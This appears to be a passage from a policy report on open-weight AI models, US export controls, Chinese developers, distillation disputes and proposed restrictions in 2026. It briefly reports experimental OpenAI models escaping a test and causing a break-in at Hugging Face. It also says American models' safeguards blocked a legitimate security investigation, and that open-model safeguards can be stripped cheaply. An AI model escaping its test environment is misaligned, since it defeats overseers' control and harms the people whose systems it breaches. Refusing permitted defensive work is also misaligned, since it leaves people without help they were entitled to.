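If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on its release day, the same letter would have achieved far less, and Anthropic's eventual fix, a filter, would have failed too. The filter works because every question to the hosted model passes through the company's systems. People running the model on their own machines could leave the filter out.

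The June order did not test whether export law can stop an American company from publishing weights. In principle the department could send a letter before the release, and officials in the 1990s did treat posting encryption code online as an export. But the department would have to know about the release in advance, and it would have to deal with the First Amendment and the general exemption for published material in the export regulations. A secret letter with immediate effect, no fixed standard and no prompt hearing before a judge lacks almost all the protections that the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman*.

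### Where export controls could still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. The control has to restrict something that a developer needs before it publishes a model and that the United States can get someone to withhold.

The withdrawn 4E091 control would have required a company to get a licence before sending the unpublished weights of its best closed model to an overseas data centre, where a thief or a foreign partner might have copied them. But it would have stopped only transfers by companies that obeyed the law, and foreign laboratories don't need American weights to train their own models. The November rule has a broader target, chips and rented computing power, which every developer of a large model needs.

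Access to closed models is also a chokepoint, to the extent that foreign developers depend on distilling them. The June order cut off any distillation of Fable 5 for 18 days, along with every legitimate use. To stop only the distillers, Anthropic would have had to know who its customers were and where they came from, which it could not establish on the evening of 12 June.

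## How far DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi depend on American models

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, and an American monopoly would have no direct power over those companies. It could slow them only by withholding something they need, most likely American research, chips, or models to distil.

### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese laboratories depended on American models at first, but not for long. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of them built their first language models on Meta's Llama after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, found that the V3 model DeepSeek released in December 2024 already matched OpenAI's GPT-4o.

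DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025 under the permissive MIT licence. The model has 671 billion weights and works through a problem step by step before answering. It was so capable for its cost that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the biggest one-day loss in market value in American stock market history.

Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of eight models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights, on 29 April 2025 under the very permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion weights, on 11 July. Its licence requires very large commercial users to credit the model. That December, the best Chinese open models tied for first place with the leading American closed models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. Meinhardt and colleagues warn that developers can game such rankings.

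Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 on 15 February 2026. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers it along with nine other open-weight designs from the first two months of that year. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. Sharma notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) that large hosting businesses must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot before offering K3.

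Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Moonshot began selling access on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. At launch the model scored 55 on an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, and that Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. No earlier open-weight model had come as close to the top.

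### Why they publish their weights

A little-known company that releases the weights of a good model gets publicity it could not afford to buy. Researchers at these laboratories also see open release as a way to earn credibility abroad, and outside programmers improve the models for free. Once several companies had released their weights, the others came under pressure to follow. Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of China's strongest defenders of closed models.

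The companies make their money from other products. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and a business that builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Moonshot sells access to its own models, and Sharma cites reports that this revenue tripled after K3 came out.

Scarce computing power gives smaller developers another reason to publish their weights. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud, so they could not easily serve users worldwide, even if those users were willing to pay. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the models on their own chips. DeepSeek can also install its models on a customer's own machines, and by March 2025 at least 72 local government agencies in China had reportedly integrated them.

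The Chinese government has encouraged open source since at least its 2017 AI plan, and it now presents open models abroad as a fairer alternative to American export controls. But Meinhardt and colleagues find that the government has mostly created good conditions, such as a large supply of trained engineers, and has seldom paid for open models directly. DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state support before it became famous. Beijing could stop encouraging releases, or forbid them.

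An American monopoly would leave most of these motives in place and might strengthen some. If a national project stopped selling access abroad, its former customers would need another supplier, and Chinese companies would have a strong reason to compete for them. In the longer run, though, those companies might have less reason to give models away. Open release suits a challenger trying to win customers from a stronger rival. Moonshot has already tightened its terms, from asking large users of K2 to credit it to asking large hosts of K3 to make a deal with it. With no American rival on the market, it could publish later or charge more.

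### How many people use the models

Nobody can count the users of a model that runs on private machines, so the available figures are all proxies, such as downloads. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads on Hugging Face and American developers for 15.8 percent, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models there, and 63 percent of newly published fine-tuned models were Chinese or built on a Chinese model.

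Download counts are a poor measure of use, because a bank may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while a programmer's automated tests may download the same file every night. Counts of fine-tuned models mostly reflect what hobbyists and researchers like to work with.

OpenRouter traffic measures use more directly, though only among developers who can switch models easily. Chinese open models had about 61 percent of usage among the top models there in 2026. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain share mainly in repetitive automated tasks, where a cheap model is often good enough. The figures show that Chinese models are popular with developers, but not what share of all AI use goes to Chinese models.

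The price differences are large enough to attract customers. Britain's AI Security Institute ran models through a long simulated cyberattack in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Each run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### How far behind they are

On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka used a version of the Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro scored 337. The 93 days are the time since the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to score at least 337. By December the best closed score was 368.

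The same calculation gave 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. The lag grew by a day each day for the next 29 days because no better open model appeared. It will keep growing at that rate until one does and then drop suddenly, so it is fairer to compare models on their release dates. R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, so the Chinese lag seems to be shrinking. However, three models are weak evidence of a trend, and Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024.

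*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. Epoch combines several cybersecurity tests into one scale. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (released in March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (released in April, 162), according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The estimated lag is the time from those two releases to October. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

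Timing explains part of the gap between Raschka's figure and Epoch's. Epoch measured on 16 October, shortly before K3.1 Pro came out, while Raschka measured a month after its weights became public. If Kimi K3 had still been the best open model on 16 October, Raschka's method would have given

95 + 81 = 176 days,

or nearly six months. That is an upper limit, because other open models may have overtaken K3 by then. Even so, general ability and hacking ability may have been closer together in October than the two published figures suggest.

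The rest of the gap probably reflects real differences between skills. For example, Epoch found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The measured lag also depends on whether the tests are public. *How far behind are open models?* covered 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, sometimes by accident if the questions end up in the training data. If open developers do this more than closed ones, public tests understate their lag.

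In its own tests, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the best open model performed as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer tests weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

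| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 93 days |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the two earlier general estimates. According to Epoch AI, the average for early 2026 corresponded to 8 points on its general index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

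These methods can compare only models that outsiders have tested, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a national project kept its best models secret, outsiders could not calculate the lag.

### What they take from American research

American research shaped all of these models. They are all transformers, and the early Chinese models copied Llama's design and used its weights. A monopoly could not withdraw the research, design or weights that Chinese developers already have.

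A national monopoly could classify new methods, but American companies already keep many of their best ones secret, and Chinese developers have coped. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason step by step, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. DeepSeek's R1 reached a similar level 130 days later. Competitors can see from a publicly sold model that an approach works, which may save them much of the effort of finding it.

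Chinese developers can also draw on one another's research. More than a dozen Chinese organisations publish powerful models, usually with a technical report. DeepSeek published its report on R1 two days after the model and later put a fuller version through peer review. The French company Mistral had already built mixture-of-experts models, but DeepSeek found a particularly efficient form of the design. Moonshot later built K3 as a mixture of experts too. If Americans stopped publishing their research, Chinese developers and American researchers outside the project would both lose access to some future ideas.

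### What they take from American models

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of secretly distilling American models on a large scale and targeting Claude Fable 5 in particular. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable 5's answers were used to train K3.

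Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted his reply, along with researchers who called the accusation political and pointed out that nobody owns the copyright in a model's output. The Chinese government also rejected the accusation and said that the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026).

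Xian's timeline shows that Moonshot could not have trained K3 on Fable 5's answers from the start. But it leaves out that Fable 5 was on sale for about three days in June before the export order took it offline. Distillation can also be done at the end of training, when it takes much less time, as it did for Alpaca. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5 to improve a nearly finished K3, or distilled older American models for months beforehand.

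Raschka's figures make Fable 5 look less important. K3 was 95 days behind closed models when Moonshot published its weights, so a closed model had reached K3's score by about 23 April, nearly seven weeks before Fable 5 came out. Moonshot didn't need access to Fable 5 to know that such a score was possible, and K3 did not match Fable 5. That doesn't rule out distillation, since a weaker model can learn from a stronger one without matching it.

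The House committees that reported in November went further than Kratsios and found that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on extracted abilities. The researchers' point about copyright does not refute this finding, because Moonshot could depend on American models whether or not copying them was illegal. There is no available measurement of how good K3 would have been without any American answers, and probably only Moonshot could supply one.

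If closed American models became unavailable, Chinese developers would keep the answers they had already collected and the models they had trained. They could use their own large models to train smaller ones, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into versions of Qwen and Llama with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. They could also distil American open-weight models such as Amazon's Ergo. None of these would be as good to distil from as the best closed model, so progress on the developers' most capable models would probably slow.

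If developers were cut off from distillation, they could replace some of what they lost by training models through trial and error. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1, largely by giving it problems with checkable answers and rewarding correct ones. This works well in mathematics and programming, but less well where software can't check the answers. It also takes a lot of computing power, because the model has to make many attempts. Cutting off distillation would therefore hurt Chinese developers most if they were also short of chips.

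A national project would have to sell no access to its models to cut off distillation completely. If it sold access, as Forethought expects some versions would, it could check customers' identities and watch for suspicious patterns, much as companies can today. That would make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but customers could still pass on the models' outputs, and answers that people post online would still end up in other developers' training data. Withholding access entirely would also hurt the project, because a model with few users gets little feedback, and Interconnects expects closed laboratories to gain an advantage by training their models directly on feedback from users.

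### What they take from American chips

Chips are the hardest of the three inputs to replace. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of its most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the Chinese interest in efficient designs partly to this shortage.

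Chinese companies still want American chips. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If the chip accusation is true, it shows how much Moonshot needed the chips and how weak the controls were. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing power is meant to close part of this gap.

China is also trying to replace the chips. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. When it released its latest model in spring 2026, eight Chinese chipmakers had it running on their hardware the same day, according to Sharma. This is good evidence that China can run its best models on its own chips. Training is more demanding because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly for weeks. A model that runs on Chinese chips may still have needed Nvidia chips for training.

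If a complete cut-off left China with no new chips from any source, its share of the world's computing power would fall from 10 percent to 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two. This assumes that the world total grows about 2.5 times a year, the rate at which the computing power added each quarter has grown since 2024. The calculation exaggerates the effect, because China would still make its own chips, but even a partial cut-off would leave its developers far behind in the number and size of experiments they could run.

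The Chinese developers would keep the chips they already had. A company that could train K3 in 2026 could train a stronger model on the same machines in 2028, using two more years of better methods. A chip shortage would therefore lengthen their lag behind American models without stopping open models from improving. If an ability were dangerous at a fixed level, a shortage could only delay an open model from reaching that level.

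The US government already restricts chip sales without a monopoly. A national project might tighten supply a little more by buying so many chips that fewer were left to smuggle or rent. It might also persuade Beijing to put more money into Chinese chips, which would make China's chip shortage worse at first and less severe later.

### What a longer delay would be worth

The best evidence on the value of delay comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own from start to finish. According to Just Security, only 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and 40 other organisations were to get early access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, reports that these defenders found more than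 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that restricted access works, and finding a flaw is only the start of fixing it. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's scale in October, still below Mythos Preview's 165, so defenders may have had somewhat longer than five months. The number of flaws found is still impressive. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview's weights in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day.

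Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that a leak of Mythos in April would have been a disaster. In early autumn, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine, because little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Programmers then faced a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, which they called "Black October". Lambert still largely holds the earlier view but now thinks "fine" understated the cost and disruption of fixing so much software.

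The calm after GLM-5.3 is weak evidence for Lambert's original claim, because defenders had been patching for months by then and the calm could equally be a result of the delay. October's surge of disclosures does not settle the matter either, since defenders, attackers or both could be finding more flaws.

Patches also have to reach users. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet released in an update. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. An attacker would still have to lure people to a malicious website, but the experiment shows that publishing a fix can expose everyone who has not installed it. A head start is therefore worth much more for software that can update overnight, such as a browser, than for old hospital equipment that may take years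 to replace.

Delay hurts defenders who don't get early access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source programmers need strong tools as much as large companies do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports a case that supports this argument, in which Hugging Face used a Z.ai model to investigate a break-in after safeguards stopped American models from helping.

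A national project could lengthen the delay without any benefit if officials kept the best model secret even from the companies that maintain important software, because those companies would learn about new kinds of attack only when everyone else did. To benefit from the delay, the project would have to run something like Anthropic's programme, preferably with more than about 50 organisations, though each additional organisation would make a leak of access more likely.

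The delay could also shrink again for reasons outside the project's control. Better training methods would let Chinese developers do more with the chips they have, and better Chinese chips would ease the shortage. Theft of the project's weights could remove most of the delay at once. If Washington later sold access to the project's models to earn money or win allies, foreign developers could start distilling them the same day.

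## What Washington could do about foreign open models after Kimi K3

A national project might slow foreign developers, but Americans could keep using the models those developers publish unless the government restricted that too. Washington argued about such restrictions for months after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. By December, the federal government had done much more to control its own use of Chinese models than use by anyone else.

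### Threats in July

Before K3 appeared, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported on 17 June that the Trump administration was delaying the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. The worry was reasonable. On 8 June the Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies, and two weeks later China announced measures against 56 American entities, probably in response, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026).

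K3 revived the idea. When Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". On 24 July, Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that some listings seemed certain. Moonshot published the weights three days later anyway. China's commerce ministry rejected the charge but argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

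Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists the other measures officials floated, including an emergency declaration restricting commercial dealings in Chinese models, a ban on government use, official warnings and disclosure rules. The list doesn't include making American companies liable for the Chinese models they host, although that might affect more customers than any measure on it.

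*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the listings Uren expected had not happened by 15 October. By then Anthropic had introduced its own defences against distillation. The company said these defences had cut the amount of reasoning customers could extract from its models by 90 to 99 percent, and had led it to ban tens of thousands of accounts. David Sacks, a prominent AI adviser to Trump, suggested that such defences might make government action less urgent.

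On 19 October the State Department did sanction five Chinese companies, but for an unrelated reason: their links to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026).

### What the government adopted

The main new restriction was an order telling federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry protested against it on 20 October, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry mentioned no exceptions and didn't say whether the order covers contractors. Contractors were probably still free to use the models a month later, because the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China were then recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal contract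 work.

The Pentagon's June listing also affects purchasing, since it keeps the named companies from getting US military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *China hits back at U.S. sanctions restricting its exports to American defense* (2026). But it doesn't stop anyone from downloading Qwen for free, which doesn't require signing a contract with Alibaba.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would close that gap by banning the Defense Department from buying, deploying or using models from ten named developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had passed the other. The China FIREWALL Act would impose a similar ban on the whole federal government. A third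 bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

| Measure | Status | Whom it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon listing of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent | Adopted 8 June | The listed companies, as military contractors |
| Order against Chinese AI in civilian agencies | Adopted by 20 October | Federal civilian agencies |
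| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Still a bill in mid-October | The Defense Department |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced 1 October | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software |
| Entity Listing of DeepSeek or Moonshot | Not adopted by mid-October | Anyone sending the companies American technology |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July | Anyone dealing with the sanctioned company |

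### Why it began with its own purchases

The government needs no new power over anyone else to refuse to buy a product. J. P. Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, opposes a general ban but thinks the government has plenty of room to refuse particular AI products or to favour American ones. A purchasing rule also avoids most of the First Amendment problems that a ban on publication would cause. It is easier to enforce than a ban, because agencies can order their staff to remove software and require suppliers to declare what their products contain. Companies that sell nothing to the government can carry on as before, so they have less reason to fight it.

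The effects can still spread into private business. Under the FIREWALL Act, an American company could not sell the government an application built on a Chinese model. Zhou expects companies with federal customers might cut back on Chinese models generally. That seems likely, since maintaining two versions of a product is expensive. Software companies faced a similar choice under encryption export rules in the 1990s.

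But an agency can't always tell which model is inside a product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on a model from Moonshot. The public found out only because an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models a product uses and where they came from.

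Even an honest supplier might not know what to put on the list. Section 1651 would also cover models "substantially derived" from a restricted one, including by fine-tuning or distillation. A lightly altered copy of K3 would clearly qualify. An American model trained on a million examples, 10,000 of them answers from Qwen, is a less clear case. Without a strict definition, officials could ban a good deal of American work, but developers could stay just outside a strict one.

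### Entity Listing, sanctions and trade law

The Entity List is badly suited to keeping a model out of the United States because it controls what people send to a foreign company, and an American who downloads K3 is receiving something. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) says a listing would have effectively stopped American companies from using the developer's models without a licence. That hasn't happened with Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which is already on the list. Its weights are public, and Hugging Face, an American company, ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware in July. Z.ai also released the more powerful GLM-5.3 in September.

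A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, which might delay its next model. It might also persuade a cautious American company to avoid Moonshot's models even where using them is legal. It would not remove copies of K3 already on people's servers.

Treasury sanctions would go further because they usually forbid Americans to deal with a company or its property at all. Americans could no longer buy access from Moonshot, and large hosting businesses would probably have to drop K3 too, since they need Moonshot's agreement to offer it. But many business users have no such dealings to cut off. Airbnb and DoorDash both told the House committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had not paid any.

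It is unclear whether sanctions would make it illegal to run a file someone has already downloaded. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury could not sanction cryptocurrency software that ran by itself and that nobody could own or control. Moonshot offers K3's weights under a licence and has a better claim to own them than anyone had to that software, so the government could argue that the ruling does not apply. It would also have to address the exception for "informational materials" in the president's emergency powers.

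Just Security suggests that Anthropic take any complaint to the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports that infringe intellectual property. A complaint there would at least require evidence, which Kratsios did not provide. However, in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the Commission has power over physical goods but not over data sent electronically. Under current law, the Commission could perhaps block imports of hard drives containing model weights, but it could not block downloads of them.

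### Hosts, repositories and private machines

Congress could restrict commercial use directly by forbidding American cloud companies to host named models, or by making the companies liable for harm the models cause. The companies are easy to find, and few customers could afford the hardware to run K3 themselves. A ban would be simpler to follow, because under a liability rule each company would have to guess how much a Chinese model might cost it in court. Liability would also do little to reduce dependence on China, because a reliable Chinese model might never give anyone grounds to sue.

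The law would have to define hosting. A company that sells answers from K3 clearly hosts it, but a company that rents out empty servers may not know that a customer has installed Qwen on one. If the rule covered both companies, cloud providers would have to inspect their customers' machines, which banks and hospitals would strongly resist. If it covered only companies that sell answers, large businesses could rent servers and run the models themselves. A hosting rule would therefore need to be combined with a ban on corporate use.

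Washington could also order repositories such as Hugging Face to delete K3. That would make the model less convenient to get, much as the DeCSS orders did with DeCSS, but people could still use torrents or a foreign site such as ModelScope, which Alibaba runs. The order would also raise more serious free-speech problems than a rule about hosting, because a repository distributes the file to readers and researchers.

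Private downloads are the hardest to control because a model running on an offline computer produces no bill and no network traffic. The government could punish possession if it found a copy during another investigation, but it would have little means of searching for copies.

### Mollick's argument for an incomplete ban

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies how people use AI at work, argues that a ban on corporate use and hosting of foreign open models would work even if downloads continued. His argument is persuasive for ordinary businesses. A large company has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it, and it would be foolish to risk prosecution to save money on customer service.

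Airbnb and DoorDash, two businesses the House committees examined, have both used Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 each to run. According to IANS, DoorDash said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but that one, which was built into a larger system, could take six months. If other large companies are like DoorDash, a ban with a year's notice would end most of their use of Chinese models without much disruption. The ban would presumably raise their costs, since they chose these models partly for price.

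Smaller companies might find it harder. In a letter of 22 July, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies warned that a ban would "function as a tax on intelligence" while foreign competitors kept the cheaper models. The letter cited a survey in which nearly half of the responding founders used open-weight models in their products. That figure covers open models from every country, so it doesn't show how many founders depend on Chinese ones, but it does suggest that a ban would hurt them less if good American substitutes existed. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open-weight model in October, but the House committees still found no competitive alternative in November.

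Companies could also easily violate a ban without knowing it. An American company might buy software from a European supplier and never learn that it ran on K3. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Mollick's argument can hold despite some violations, because a ban that removed 90 percent of business use would still greatly reduce dependence on China. But if the banned models were the cheapest, companies that didn't check their suppliers carefully would have an advantage over those that did.

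### Attackers and people abroad

Besides dependence, the House committees are concerned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and they say that someone could strip its safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A ban on corporate use would do almost nothing about this risk, because a criminal could run the model privately or rent a server in another country.

The committees mention a case in which American restrictions on business use would have made no obvious difference. In late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. If the attacker was buying access to the model from a host, that host could have closed the account, but an American rule would have applied only to an American host.

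A ban might also leave defenders worse off. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July after an American model's safeguards blocked its investigation of a break-in. Experimental OpenAI models that had escaped from a test were responsible for the break-in. Using GLM-5.2, the company worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it said would usually take days. Uren points out that running the model in-house also kept sensitive data from leaving the company. This is a good argument for exempting security work from a ban, as the FIREWALL Act would allow for government agencies. The case against having any ban is weaker, because an American open model, or a closed one with special access for defenders, could do the same job.

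People in other countries would keep their access to Chinese models whatever Washington decided. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) objects that this would put American researchers at a disadvantage. If a hosting ban applied to American hosts' foreign customers, those customers could move to hosts elsewhere. American hosts would then lose business, while the global market for Chinese models might hardly shrink.

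### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and many other companies signed an open letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Amazon, which sell closed models, also signed, but Anthropic did not. The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They argue that open weights lower prices, let customers keep control of their data and give defenders tools to match attackers'. They also accept that developers can't take weights back, and that unlawful copying of closed models deserves a targeted legal response.

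The letter never mentions China, so it doesn't explain why a company should trust a model trained there. It says many outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, as they do with open-source software. That is partly true, but nobody can read weights as they read source code, and the House committees warn that ordinary tests may miss some of the ways Chinese models behave differently. Many of the signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, cloud companies rent them out, and DoorDash uses the models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said more bluntly than the letter that "open-source models that are excellent should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

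Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous abilities "a public good". According to SiliconANGLE, he wanted the government to restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent large-scale distillation and require safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

Just Security suspects that this would let Washington approve Western open models and use unproven claims of distillation to ban their Chinese competitors. Anthropic would certainly benefit, since it competes with the Chinese models. But the suspicion applies mainly to the distillation part of Amodei's proposal. A testing rule wouldn't need to consider whether a developer copied Anthropic, because a model that can help build a dangerous virus is equally dangerous either way.

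### Ball's argument about investment

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, argues that open weights discourage investment in frontier models. Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a comparable open model appears. The developer needs six months to recover the training cost. If the open model arrives after three months and competition then wipes out the profit, the developer loses $1.5 billion and may not train the next one.

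Critics of this view have several replies. The industry letter argues that competition encourages innovation. Closed developers may also still profit when an open rival appears, because open models cost money to run and some customers will pay for the best model or for a supplier they trust. So far closed developers have kept releasing stronger models with Chinese ones close behind, although they committed much of the money before K3 came out. Schnapper-Casteras compares Ball's warning of "full AI communism" to the Microsoft chief executive's claim in 2000 that Linux had the characteristics of communism. But the first working version of Linux didn't require billions of dollars, so the comparison doesn't answer the point about cost.

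Ball also said he didn't think distillation could explain away K3's performance. If he is right, stopping distillation would do little to protect American companies' profits, because the Chinese models would be nearly as good without it. A ban on corporate use of those models would protect profits better, at least inside the United States. A national project would need this protection less, since Congress could pay for training even if the project sold nothing.

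### Testing every model

Just Security proposes a single rule for all capable models, American or Chinese, open or closed. A model could enter the US market only after passing tests for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control, and would be barred if later tests found a flaw. China already makes developers submit models before offering them to the public there, mainly to check their political content. If Moonshot refused to cooperate, American testers could still download the weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has already done a preliminary analysis of K3.

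The same test would probably be harder for open models to pass. The developer of a closed model can point to filters and account checks that stop customers from misusing a dangerous ability. A tester has to assume that someone will remove an open model's safeguards, so the same weights could pass or fail depending on how the developer planned to release them. This difference is fair if the rule is meant to limit risk, but above some level of ability nearly every open model would fail. The rule would then become a ban on open release, which the industry letter's signatories would presumably oppose.

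If a Chinese model failed, the government would again have to enforce the result through hosts, businesses and its own agencies. It could take the model off the American market, but people could still download the weights.

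## China's draft export controls on AI models

Only the Chinese government can stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, although the US government can keep the model out of American offices and cloud services. The companies, their staff and most of their chips are in China, and Chinese courts are unlikely to overturn a publication ban on free-speech grounds. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that the Chinese government could prevent releases by legal or other means. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably thought the risk was acceptable.

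Chinese authorities have been quick to intervene in technology deals. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China. In June the government tightened its control of overseas deals that involve Chinese technology or data.

### The tiered proposal and Xi's speech

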